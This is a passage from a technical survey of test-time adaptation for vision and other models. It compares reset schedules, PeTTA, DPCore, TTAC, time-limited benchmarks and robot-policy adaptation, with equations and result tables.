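Setting $C=700$ (running 7 points low for 100 steps) and $h=0.001$ (losing one point per 1,000 steps) reproduces all six figures to within 0.6 points and gives a best interval of about 1,200 steps. Resetting too often lowers accuracy much more here than resetting somewhat too rarely, but this tradeoff would differ on another stream. If the model never deteriorates, as with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, $h$ is close to zero and there is no reason to reset.

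*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, by Lim, Hwang and Lee, measured both sides of this trade-off on CCC-Hard by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets. About 60 per cent of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The other 40 per cent lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier best. Overall, the average reset lowered accuracy by about two points in the short term. Without any resets, however, the same method averaged only 0.3 per cent accuracy over these streams, compared with 9.8 per cent with them.

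*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes resetting for these sudden drops and for requiring a reset interval that will not suit every stream. It extends the study of long streams to artistic renderings and DomainNet, and to newer methods with slowly changing teachers, which should in theory be stable. Its own method, IT, has no interval to tune. The paper describes IT's performance as comparable to RDumb's, so the gain is in convenience and steadiness more than in accuracy.

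### Why early gains turn into harm

Press and colleagues observed that accuracy rose and then fell, which fits the account in *The Entropy Enigma* that prolonged entropy minimisation undoes its own early gains. They reproduced this pattern in a model small enough to inspect, which applies batch normalisation and then a linear classifier to data with two input features and two classes. The shift rotates the data slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes.

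Entropy minimisation adjusts how heavily the classifier relies on each feature. With moderate noise, the weights converge to a good direction. With strong noise, they reach that direction but then move past it, because large random values along the noisy feature also produce confident predictions. Entropy keeps falling while accuracy collapses. The weights grow steadily in this model. They also grew in a real ResNet-50, but the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring weight size would detect the failure too late.

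Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed a different kind of learner, one that trains on its own labels. Its inputs are single numbers from two classes, 0 and 1, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier stores a centre for each class, labels each input with the likelier class, and moves that class's centre a little towards the inputs it has just labelled. If a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs labelled 0 really belong to class 1, the average of those inputs is

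$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mu_0+\epsilon\,\mu_1 .$$

Wrong labels therefore pull the centre of class 0 towards class 1. If $m$ is its present position, it moves further in that direction whenever

$$\epsilon>1-\frac{|m-\mu_1|}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}.$$

Suppose the means are 0 and 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The centre of class 0 drifts from 0 to 0.2, where the condition no longer holds. It would stay there if the error rate stayed at 0.1, but the boundary between the classes has also moved, from 1.0 to 1.1 if both have the same spread, so some class 1 inputs that were labelled correctly are now labelled 0. This raises $\epsilon$, and the centre moves again. The process continues until one centre covers all the data and class 1 is no longer predicted.

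Hoang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that flipped a tenth of the correct class 1 labels at every step. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate. The theory explains how errors compound once they occur often enough, but it takes the errors as given and cannot predict whether a particular network in fog will make enough of them.

It suggests that similar classes should merge first, because their centres lie close together. This happened in a real network that had adapted to CIFAR-10-C twenty times with RoTTA. It classified almost every animal as a deer and almost every vehicle as an aeroplane.

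### PeTTA: staying near the source when conditions return

Hoang's test setting, recurring test-time adaptation, takes RoTTA's combination of changing corruptions and clustered classes and repeats the full stream twenty times. A surveillance camera, for example, records alternating day and night for years, and a method should at least keep its accuracy when a condition returns. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error rose from 24.6 per cent in the first round to 70.3 in the last, compared with 43.5 for the unadapted network. On ImageNet-C, its error fell to 61.8 per cent by the third round and then climbed to 99.6, so a test of three rounds or fewer would have missed the failure.

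PeTTA (persistent test-time adaptation) keeps RoTTA's memory and normalisation but varies how fast the model may change. For each class $y$, it compares the running average of the model's features, $\hat\mu^y$, with the average for source images, $\mu_0^y$:

$$\gamma^y=1-\exp\!\Big(-(\hat\mu^y-\mu_0^y)^{\top}(\Sigma_0^y)^{-1}(\hat\mu^y-\mu_0^y)\Big),$$

where $\Sigma_0^y$ holds the variances of the source features. The result is 0 for a model whose features have not moved and approaches 1 as they drift. With $\bar\gamma$ as the average over the classes predicted in the batch, PeTTA sets

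$$\lambda=\bar\gamma\,\lambda_0,\qquad \eta=(1-\bar\gamma)\,\eta_0 .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the source weights, and $\eta$ is how much the teacher moves toward the student at each step. At $\bar\gamma=0.8$, the penalty is at four-fifths of its full strength and the teacher updates at a fifth of its normal rate. An anchor loss also trains the student to keep its predictions close to the source model's.

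The anchor loss accounts for much of PeTTA's improvement. On ImageNet-C, the average error over twenty rounds was 93.4 per cent without any of these additions, 68.1 with the anchor loss alone and 60.5 with all of them. A fixed penalty on the weights hardly helped, at 92.9. PeTTA therefore keeps working over repeated rounds largely because the source model continues to guide its training.

The table compares PeTTA with resetting. Hoang's group applied the resets to RoTTA because the original RDumb's loss was not designed for clustered classes.

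| Error (%), average of 20 rounds | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA, never reset | 51.3 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 87.9 |
| RoTTA, reset every 1,000 images | 31.9 | 36.6 | 44.3 | 72.8 |
| RoTTA, reset after each full round | 24.8 | 35.4 | 44.2 | 67.6 |
| PeTTA | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |

Hoang and colleagues describe 1,000 images as the interval that Press's group had selected, but that interval was 1,000 steps of 64 images. A model reset every 1,000 images learns from only about 16 batches each time, well within the range where shorter intervals sharply reduce accuracy. PeTTA's lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 2.0 points on three of the datasets when the comparison model is reset after each round, which is closer to the original interval, but remains 7.1 points on ImageNet-C. Part of the ImageNet-C lead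 was already present in the first round, when PeTTA's error was 65.3 per cent against 67.0. PeTTA's error then fell to 59.1 per cent by the fourth round, while the other model started again each round. This is good evidence that PeTTA had retained something useful.

PeTTA relies on source statistics to guide its adaptation, which limits where it can run. For the corruption datasets, Hoang's group estimated these statistics from the clean versions of the test images, though a random quarter of those images worked nearly as well.

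PeTTA also beat RDumb on CCC in Hoang's test, with 64 per cent error against 75, but RDumb was again run with the short reset interval. When Lim and colleagues ran both methods in one codebase and kept RDumb's original loss and interval, RDumb did better, with 49.5, 39.4 and 9.8 per cent accuracy on the three levels of CCC against PeTTA's 36.9, 22.6 and 6.0. Adding scheduled resets to PeTTA changed its results by less than 0.3 points. PeTTA does stay stable over 7.5 million images, but on shuffled classes it adapts too slowly to match RDumb, which adapts faster and resets.

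### DPCore and ReservoirTTA: separate states for separate conditions

Both resetting and PeTTA use one set of weights for every condition, so adapting a car's model to a tunnel can overwrite its earlier adaptation to fog. An alternative is to store several adaptations and reuse the one that fits the current condition.

*DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on streams in which conditions return at irregular times and for irregular periods, as on a mountain road with sun, tunnels, valley fog and sudden showers. It draws the durations from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how quickly and unpredictably the conditions alternate.

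DPCore leaves the weights of a vision transformer alone and adds eight learnable vectors, called a prompt, to the sequence of image patches that the network processes. For the first batch, it learns a prompt that brings the mean and standard deviation of the batch's features close to those of 300 unlabelled source images. It stores this prompt with the batch's original feature statistics. For each later batch it proceeds as follows:

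1. It compares the batch's statistics with all the stored ones and mixes the stored prompts, giving most weight to those from similar batches.
2. It checks how far the mixture reduces the distance to the source features.
3. If the distance falls to less than 80 per cent of its original value, DPCore refines the mixture by one step and updates the stored prompts in proportion to their weights.
4. Otherwise it treats the condition as new and learns another prompt from scratch.

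The group's tests show why one prompt does not suit every type of corruption. A prompt learned on Gaussian noise gave an error of 40.4 per cent on shot noise, close to the 39.9 per cent from a prompt learned on shot noise itself. On reduced contrast, the Gaussian-noise prompt raised the error from 91.4 to 95.7 per cent.

On ImageNet-C with the corruptions in regular blocks, DPCore's error was 39.9 per cent, against 55.8 without adaptation. When the corruptions lasted for irregular durations, its error rose to 42.1 per cent and its store grew from 14 prompts to 25. The same change raised Tent's error from 51.0 to 57.1 per cent, which is worse than not adapting. The error of ViDA, a stronger method that adds trainable modules to the network, rose from 43.4 to 52.1 per cent.

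On ACDC's real road images, repeated for three rounds, DPCore's overlap score rose from 62.1 to 62.8 when the conditions came in regular blocks. When the conditions lasted for irregular durations, which more closely resembles driving, the score fell from 61.4 to 60.7. That was still well above the unadapted network's 56.7, so the store preserved most of the benefit.

Zhang and Mehra's group did not include a scheduled reset in these main comparisons. The closest equivalent was a version of DPCore that learned a new prompt for every batch, and so discarded what it had learned after every 64 images. Its error was 48.3 per cent, 8.4 points above the full method's, and it took over six times as long. Since RDumb resets a thousand times less often, this result gives little indication of how DPCore would compare with it. DPCore also assumes that each batch comes from a single condition, and it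 needs a buffer if images arrive one at a time.

ReservoirTTA, a 2025 method by Vray, Tomar and colleagues, likewise keeps several adapted states for returning domains, and it can be added to existing methods. Lim and colleagues compared it with scheduled resets on three existing methods. It beat resetting on all three on CCC-Medium, by 0.8 to 2.6 points, but lost on all three on CCC-Hard, by 1.7 to 8.6 points. A plausible reason is that the unadapted network is wrong about 98 times in 100 on CCC-Hard, so the stored states are damaged by learning from bad labels, and reusing them brings back the damage.

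### Resetting only when predictions narrow

A schedule resets healthy and failing models alike. SAR and OriTTA already restore weights when they detect signs of collapse, and Lim and colleagues built a method for long streams around the same idea. Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR) watches how concentrated the predictions are. It averages the class scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities $\hat p$, and computes

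$$c_t=\sum_k \hat p_k\log\hat p_k .$$

$c_t$ rises as the predictions concentrate in fewer classes, like the diversity term in SHOT's loss. ASR resets when $c_t$ exceeds its moving average. On CCC-Hard, the correlation between $c_t$ and the model's true accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. Averaging probabilities instead of scores made the reset trigger fail, and accuracy dropped to 0.7 per cent. Confident predictions have larger scores, so averaging scores gives more weight to the predictions that contribute most to a collapse.

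When ASR triggers a reset, it restores only some layers, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. It restores more layers the further $c_t$ lies above its average. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards an average of their values before earlier resets, which helps the model recover part of what it lost in the reset.

The alarm cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a street that really is full of pedestrians. The moving average catches up if the imbalance lasts, but a sudden change can trigger a false alarm. Lim and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm, and in their test lowering the threshold raised accuracy even though it produced more of them. Resets also depend partly on the time since the last one. The average starts high after each reset and sinks towards the current level, so ordinary fluctuation will eventually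 trigger another reset even when nothing is wrong. About 38 per cent of ASR's resets lowered accuracy at first, nearly the same share as with RDumb, but the average drop was 2.5 points, compared with 11.6 for RDumb.

Both the timing of the resets and the partial restoration contributed to accuracy. On one CCC-Hard stream, replacing the alarm with a fixed interval of 20,000 steps lowered accuracy from 21.4 to 17.2 per cent, and restoring all layers at every alarm lowered it to 16.0. The alarm responds only to concentrated output, so a model that confuses classes while still using all of them evenly would not trigger it.

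### Where persistence beats a schedule

The fairest comparison available is by Lim and colleagues, who added each scheme to the same method, ROID. ROID corrects predictions for class frequencies and keeps mixing some of the source weights back into the current ones. They tested on CCC and on two recurring streams of twenty rounds each. One stream repeats the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the source model scores below 10 per cent, and the other repeats four image styles, including sketches, in 109 classes.

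| Accuracy (%) | ROID, never reset | Reset every 1,000 steps | ReservoirTTA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Easy | 49.9 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| CCC-Medium | 40.5 | 40.1 | 40.9 | 42.8 |
| CCC-Hard | 12.5 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 22.2 |
| Recurring corruptions, round 1 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| Recurring corruptions, round 20 | 38.0 | 35.8 | 37.1 | 43.0 |
| Recurring styles, all rounds | 46.2 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 46.5 |

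ROID did as well or slightly better without resets than with scheduled ones, except on CCC-Hard. Scheduled resets helped a lot in the RDumb paper because the loss used there did nothing to keep the model near the source model. In Lim's runs on CCC-Medium, that loss scored 19.0 per cent without resets and 39.4 per cent with them. If a method already moves the model slightly back towards the source at every step, scheduled resets help only when the images are so hard that this pull is too weak.

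Persistence helped most on the recurring corruptions. The model reset on a schedule was no better in the twentieth round than in the first, while ROID had gained 2.7 points and ASR 7.3. ReservoirTTA began poorly and overtook the scheduled model by the end, but its average over all twenty rounds was 0.3 points lower. These results and PeTTA's on ImageNet-C are good reason to keep what a model has learned when the same conditions return and the method has some tie to the source model. On recurring styles, it made little difference whether the model was reset.

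Resetting on a fixed schedule also works less well when the stages of a stream vary in length. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly varying how long each stage of CCC lasted. On CCC-Hard, resetting every 1,000 steps raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent with regular timing, but lowered it from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent with random timing. ASR's accuracy stayed above 21 per cent in both cases.

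On very long, very hard streams that do not repeat, whether resetting works better than keeping the weights depends on the network. In tests by Lim and colleagues with a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard, ROID with scheduled resets beat every method that kept its weights. But EATA had beaten RDumb by up to 3 points on four of the nine networks that Press's group tried at this level. On a vision transformer, C-MAE, a 2024 method without resets, reached 26.9 per cent in Lim's tests, against 25.7 for ROID with scheduled resets, though it trailed by more than 8 points on each of the two easier levels. ASR with ROID beat the scheduled version by 6.8 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.4 on the transformer, but ASR also resets, and Lim's group tuned its settings on a small part of a held-out CCC-Hard stream. It also takes 60 per cent longer per batch than ROID with scheduled resets. The recurring corruptions on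 which methods that kept their weights did so well total only about 400,000 images, less than four hours of video from the car's camera.

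## Source information, repeated passes and time limits, 2022–2026

Few comparisons between adaptation methods are as fair as Lim's test of reset schemes. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and Jia (2022) sorted methods by whether they alter source training and whether they predict each test image on arrival or after repeated passes over the whole test set. Either difference can make a comparison unfair.

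### The same methods under four sets of rules

The table gives Su's error rates on CIFAR-10-C, followed by CIFAR-100-C. Without adaptation, they are 29.2 and 60.3 per cent. TTT++, a successor to test-time training, uses an extra task that compares altered views of the same image. It also matches the overall mean and covariance of the test features to stored source values. TTAC is the Su group's own method.

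| Error (%) | Ordinary source training, one pass | Extra source task, one pass | Ordinary source training, repeated passes | Extra source task, repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics | 15.5 / 43.4 | – | 15.7 / 43.3 | – |
| Tent | 14.3 / 40.7 | – | 12.6 / 36.3 | – |
| SHOT | 14.0 / 39.1 | – | 14.7 / 38.1 | – |
| Test-time training | – | – | – | 14.3 / 40.4 |
| TTT++ | 13.7 / 40.3 | 13.0 / 35.2 | – | 9.8 / 34.1 |
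| TTAC | 10.9 / 36.6 | 10.7 / 34.8 | 9.4 / 33.6 | 8.5 / 30.6 |

Under the same rules, TTAC has a lower error than TTT++ on CIFAR-10-C, by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. A comparison that ignored the rules would rank TTT++ first, because its error is 9.8 per cent in its usual form, with an extra task and repeated passes, while TTAC's is 10.9 per cent under the strictest rules.

Repeated passes lowered Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C by 4.4 percentage points but made SHOT slightly worse on CIFAR-10-C. They made almost no difference to batch-statistics adaptation, which involves no training. Altering source training had the largest effect on VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered images is tested on real ones. It cut TTAC's one-pass error there from 36.7 to 24.0 per cent, slightly below SHOT's 25.0 per cent with repeated passes. Some of that improvement may have been present before adaptation,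 since the extra training task also changes the source model.

In these experiments, a "one-pass" method can train on the same image more than once. Su and colleagues let every method keep a queue of the latest 4,096 images and train on it repeatedly, as long as no later image affects an earlier prediction. On ImageNet-C's snow images, the queue and two rounds of training per batch lowered SHOT's error from 51.5 to 46.1 per cent and TTAC's from 46.6 to 44.6. With the queue and four rounds on CIFAR-10-C, TTAC took 0.152 seconds per image, too slow for a camera at thirty frames a second. It took 0.008 seconds without the queue, and prediction alone took 0.003.

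### Class statistics as anchors

TTAC (test-time anchored clustering) stores the mean $\mu_{sk}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{sk}$ of the source features for each class $k$. As test images arrive, it groups them by predicted class, keeps a running mean $\mu_{tk}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{tk}$ for each group, and trains the encoder to reduce

$$L=\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_{sk},\Sigma_{sk})\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_{tk},\Sigma_{tk})\big),$$

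where $\mathcal N$ is a normal distribution. For a single feature, each term equals

$$\log\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}+\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-\frac12 .$$

Suppose a feature of cars has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in the source data, and fog lowers the mean to 2. The term is then 0.5. Training that raises the foggy mean to 2.5 reduces the term to 0.125.

Because mislabelled images would distort these statistics, TTAC leaves out images whose predictions have changed too much or whose average confidence is low. These images still count in a second term, which matches the mean and covariance of all test features to those of all source features.

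On CIFAR-10-C, matching class statistics alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent. Filtering the predictions lowered it to 11.3 per cent, and adding the overall term, which uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole source dataset, lowered it to 10.9. The overall term alone reached 11.7 per cent, so those two statistics were enough for most of the benefit.

### Degrees of source information

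"Source-free" and "source-based" are too coarse to describe what these methods keep.

| What remains of the source data | Examples | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled data | Ordinary domain adaptation | Training on source and target data together |
| Feature statistics | TTAC, PeTTA, DPCore | Pulling test features back towards known positions |
| Importance weights | EATA | Limiting changes to parameters that matter for source-like images |
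| The model alone | Tent, CoTTA, SHOT on a downloaded network | Losses computed from test images and the model's own weights |

To measure how much the source statistics helped, Su's group ran TTAC without them. This version replaced the class means with the classifier's weight vectors, rescaled to the length of the test features, and gave every class the same fixed covariance. The error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 10.9 to 13.7 per cent, close to SHOT's 14.0. Nearly all of TTAC's lead over SHOT therefore came from the source statistics, which SHOT did not have.

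An extended version by Su, Xu and colleagues (2023), also titled *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, calls the two cases "source-light" and "source-free" and offers a better way to reconstruct the missing means. For each class, the method keeps the source classifier's weights fixed and minimises the classification loss to find a feature vector $\mu_k$ that the classifier confidently assigns to that class. The search allows only positive values, as in the network's real features, and penalises large ones. Minimising the same loss over the covariance would shrink it to zero, so the covariance is set in advance.

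The extended method, TTAC++, also trains on confident pseudo-labels. Without source statistics, it beat the best competing method by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.4 on CIFAR-100-C. Because both changes contributed, those leads do not measure how accurate the reconstructed means were.

Su and colleagues argue that stored statistics take little memory and pose no threat to privacy. The memory claim depends on the number of classes. A covariance matrix for the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Storing a separate matrix for each class takes nearly as many numbers as the network has weights when there are ten classes, and about 80 times as many when there are 1,000. EATA's importance weights need only one number per adjustable parameter, or about 53,000 in total for this network.

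### When the stream does not wait

Most benchmarks release the next batch only when a method has finished with the last one, however long that takes. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) instead tested 15 methods on data streams that arrive at a constant speed. Its main tests used ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-3DCC, the last of which has corruptions that account for scene depth.

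In the standard version of their test, batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them. If adapting to a batch takes $k$ times the interval between batches, with $k$ rounded up to a whole number, the method can learn from only one batch in $k$. A second copy of the network labels the remaining batches using the latest available weights.

Tent takes about three batch intervals to adapt to one batch. For example, if a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds and adaptation takes 300, Tent starts on the first batch and finishes as the fourth arrives. The second and third batches receive predictions, but Tent does not learn from them. Over the 782 batches of one ImageNet-C corruption, Tent takes 261 gradient steps instead of one per batch.

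The table gives average errors on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of 64 (single images for MEMO) and a reset before each corruption. In the last column, the system has only one copy of the network, and batches that arrive while it is busy receive random labels.

| Method | Intervals per adaptation | Error without time limit (%) | Error with time limit (%) | With one network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
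| EATA | 3 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 85.3 |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2 | 63.4 | 92.6 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 | 87.0 |
| TTAC without queue | 12 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 96.5 |
| SHOT, batch by batch | 3 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 89.7 |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5 | 68.0 | – |
| Source and batch statistics mixed | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 | – |
| No adaptation | 1 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

With the time limit, SHOT rises from fifth place in this table to second, SAR falls from second to fourth, and CoTTA drops below the method that only mixes statistics. DDA, which uses an image generator to remove corruption from each input, takes 810 intervals, longer than the whole test set lasts. Its error rises from 64.4 per cent to 82.0 per cent, the same as the unadapted network's.

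Alfarra's text also states that mixing statistics beats SAR by 1.7 points under the time limit, but SAR is ahead by 3.3 points in the ImageNet-C results. On ImageNet-3DCC, mixing statistics has the lower error, at 70.5 per cent against 71.4 for SAR.

The missed batches largely explain the one-network results. Tent classifies 38.4 per cent of images correctly under the time limit. If it labels only a third of the images and the rest get random labels from 1,000 classes, accuracy falls to about 13 per cent, which matches the measured error of 87.0 per cent. Random labels are a harsh assumption for video, where a car could reuse its labels from a moment earlier.

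A time limit can also lower error. When the corruptions followed one another without resets, it reduced Tent's error, averaged over 11 orders of the corruptions, from 84.6 to 65.6 per cent, and TTAC's from 81.8 to 65.1. Both methods probably made fewer harmful updates because they missed some batches. The error of EATA, which already rejects unreliable images, rose from 56.4 to 57.7 per cent.

RoTTA is designed for difficult streams, but under the time limit its error on CIFAR-10-C with clustered classes rose from 26.5 to 49.0 per cent, above the unadapted network's 43.5. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that slow adaptation leaves RoTTA's memory with less varied images.

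### Deadlines, delays and budgets

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, point out that the network sets the speed of Alfarra's stream, whereas a camera's frame rate does not depend on the model. Rounding up to whole intervals also hides differences, because a method that takes 1.1 intervals misses as many batches as one that takes 1.9. Tempora measures time in milliseconds and allows only one copy of the network. A buffer holds the newest batch, which the network can start processing as soon as it is free.

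The framework defines three measures of utility. Discrete utility applies when batches arrive on a fixed schedule and the system loses any that it cannot process in time. It is the share of batches served, $\alpha$, multiplied by the accuracy on them:

$$U_{\text{discrete}}=\alpha\,\bar a_{\text{served}} .$$

Continuous utility applies when a user waits for each answer and values it less the later it comes. If $a_i$ is the accuracy on batch $i$ and $d_i$ the extra delay caused by adaptation, then

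$$U_{\text{continuous}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{1+d_i/(T-\lambda)},$$

where $N$ is the number of batches, $\lambda$ is the time that plain prediction takes, and $T$ is the total waiting time at which an answer loses half its value.

Amortised utility measures a model's accuracy over the whole stream when only the total extra computing time matters, as on a battery-powered drone. The model adapts until it has used up the allowed time and then stays fixed.

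Sreeram and colleagues measured $\lambda$ as 39.9 milliseconds for a ResNet-50 on a desktop graphics card, including a small safety margin. Tent took 97.1 milliseconds per batch, so if batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, it processes 41.2 per cent of them. Its accuracy on those is 40.3 per cent, which gives a discrete utility of 16.6 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for the unadapted network. With $T=50$, the extra delay of about 57 milliseconds cuts the value of each answer to 15 per cent.

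The table gives results on ImageNet-C for the strictest version of each test. CMF is a gradient-based method from 2024.

| Utility (%) | No time limit | Discrete, a batch every 39.9 ms | Continuous, $T=50$ ms | Amortised, 1-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Batch statistics | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| SHOT's information-maximisation loss | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
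| Tent | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| EATA without its penalty | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| CMF | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

The near-zero scores in the last column arise after adaptation stops. In one second, Tent can adapt on about 18 of its 781 batches. The frozen model then relies on normalisation averages collected from those few batches, and its accuracy drops to 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing. The version of SHOT in this test avoids this drop by keeping the source averages. Tent could probably avoid it too by continuing to compute batch statistics after its weights freeze, which adds only about a millisecond per batch.

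Sreeram's group ran 16 versions of the three tests on each of the 15 corruptions, making 240 timed comparisons. CMF was the most accurate method on ten corruptions without a time limit, but it came first in only 29 of the timed comparisons and did worse than no adaptation in 79. EATA without its penalty came first in 103 of them, although it was not the most accurate method on any corruption when time was unlimited.

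Time limits matter more when data arrives faster. When batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, the average rank correlation with the untimed results was −0.19. At a quarter of that rate it was 0.97, so the usual untimed benchmarks ranked the methods in almost the same order. Sreeram and colleagues calculate that the faster rate corresponds to about 53 cameras at thirty frames a second, and the slower one to 13. A single car camera fills batches far more slowly, which leaves ample time for Tent on the same hardware. A smaller processor would leave less time. On a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive single-board computer, the mix of winning methods changed again, because gradient-based methods are less well optimised for ordinary processors.

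### Memory and forward-only adaptation

Some devices cannot run gradient-based adaptation however much time is allowed. To compute a gradient, the program must keep intermediate results from the whole network in memory, even if it changes only a few parameters. On ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, Tent used 5,165 MB of memory, compared with 832 MB for a forward pass alone. Chips built only for prediction may not support gradients.

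*Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024) introduced FOA, which learns a prompt for a vision transformer without computing gradients. For each batch, it tries many candidate prompts, scores them by the entropy of the predictions and the distance of the features from source statistics, and moves its search towards the best ones. FOA uses less memory than gradient-based methods, but it needs many forward passes per batch and some source information.

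### Offline, batch and online methods side by side

Yu and colleagues measured how much repeated passes help by running online methods ten times over each test set. The table gives accuracy on two corruption benchmarks. SHOT and AdaContrast are offline methods, so they have no one-pass result.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C, one pass | CIFAR-10-C, repeated passes | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, repeated passes |
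|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.8 | 81.7 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| CoTTA | 80.7 | 84.1 | 38.9 | 46.6 |
| EATA | 81.5 | 82.9 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| SHOT | – | 80.8 | – | 45.1 |
| AdaContrast | – | 84.2 | – | 27.5 |

CoTTA gained the most from repeated passes, probably because its slowly changing teacher needs many updates. On ImageNet-C, EATA did better in one pass than any dedicated offline method did with the whole test set.

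The order reversed on natural shifts, where the best methods on Office-Home and DomainNet both worked offline and ten passes often did not help the online methods. The best online method on these datasets was T3A, which changes only the classifier, replacing each class's weight vector with an average of the features of test images with confident predictions. On corrupted images, T3A was the weakest online method. Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to batch normalisation, whose means and variances shift less between image styles than between clean and corrupted images.

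Yu's group also ran the online methods with and without resets between corruptions. Without resets, Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 43.8 to 37.1 per cent and SAR's from 45.9 to 40.5, but EATA lost only half a point. On CIFAR-10-C, going without resets raised CoTTA's accuracy from 80.7 to 83.5 per cent and Tent's from 79.8 to 80.9, although Wang and Fink's group had found that resets helped Tent on that dataset.

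A comparison on medical signals ranked the methods in yet another order. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested Tent, T3A and SHOT on four large pretrained models for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. The five datasets covered tasks such as detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. Tent and T3A can run during bedside monitoring, while SHOT needs a completed set of recordings, such as those from a sleep study.

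Access to all the recordings did not give SHOT an advantage. In the hardest test, models pretrained mostly on scalp recordings had to identify sleep stages from sensors worn in the ear. SHOT changed balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, by −6.8 to 0.0 points, depending on the model, Tent by −6.4 to −0.1, and T3A by −0.5 to +4.8. T3A's largest gain in the study was 18.9 points, for one model on seizure detection, but all three methods lowered performance on a dataset of normal and abnormal recordings.

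Lee and colleagues conclude that the kind of update mattered more than whether a method worked online or offline. The evidence is limited because SHOT was the only offline method, and no offline method used a gradient-free update. SHOT's preference for equal class frequencies may also have hurt its performance, since seizures take up only a small part of most recordings.

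## Which settings deployed systems allow

Researchers running a benchmark decide what an adapting model sees and when it resets, but in a deployed system much of this is already fixed. For example, a car has one camera stream, a hospital may have no copy of the training data, and a cloud service may put pictures from fifty customers into one batch. So engineers can choose only among methods whose assumptions their system meets.

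### One machine with one stream

A car or robot receives a long sequence of inputs, and consecutive inputs look alike. If it has its own copy of the weights, it can keep learning without affecting other machines, but a bad update can cause physical harm within seconds.

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, adapted walking robots at Qualcomm's research laboratory after a change in load or terrain. The network that turns sensor readings into joint commands is called the actor. Training also produces a critic, a second network that estimates how well the robot will do if it takes a given action. Developers often discard the critic after training. The group's method, TEMPO, keeps it frozen and adjusts the actor to minimise

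$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[Q\big(o_i,\pi_\theta(o_i)\big)+\lambda\,H\big(Z(o_i,\pi_\theta(o_i))\big)\Big].$$

Here $o_i$ is a set of sensor readings, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the actor's response, $Q$ is the critic's estimate of its value, and $Z$ is the critic's probability distribution over possible values. The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second favours actions whose values are less certain, whereas Tent rewards certainty. The group added the second term because a critic can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions.

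TEMPO stores up to 16,000 observations, giving priority to those with low predicted values, such as those recorded when the robot slips. After every 128 control steps, it takes one gradient step on a sample of about 2,000 stored observations. Each observation has only 49 numbers, so the memory takes about 3 MiB.

In a physical test, Alfarra and Mazzaglia's group fixed weights to two legs of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and let it adapt for four minutes on its own computer. They measured how closely it followed five walking commands, on a scale where 150 is perfect. The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7, with gains ranging from 2.0 points for one forward command to 14.8 for walking backwards. With the settings used in simulation, four minutes at the test's rate of 50 steps a second would allow only about 94 updates and would not fill the memory.

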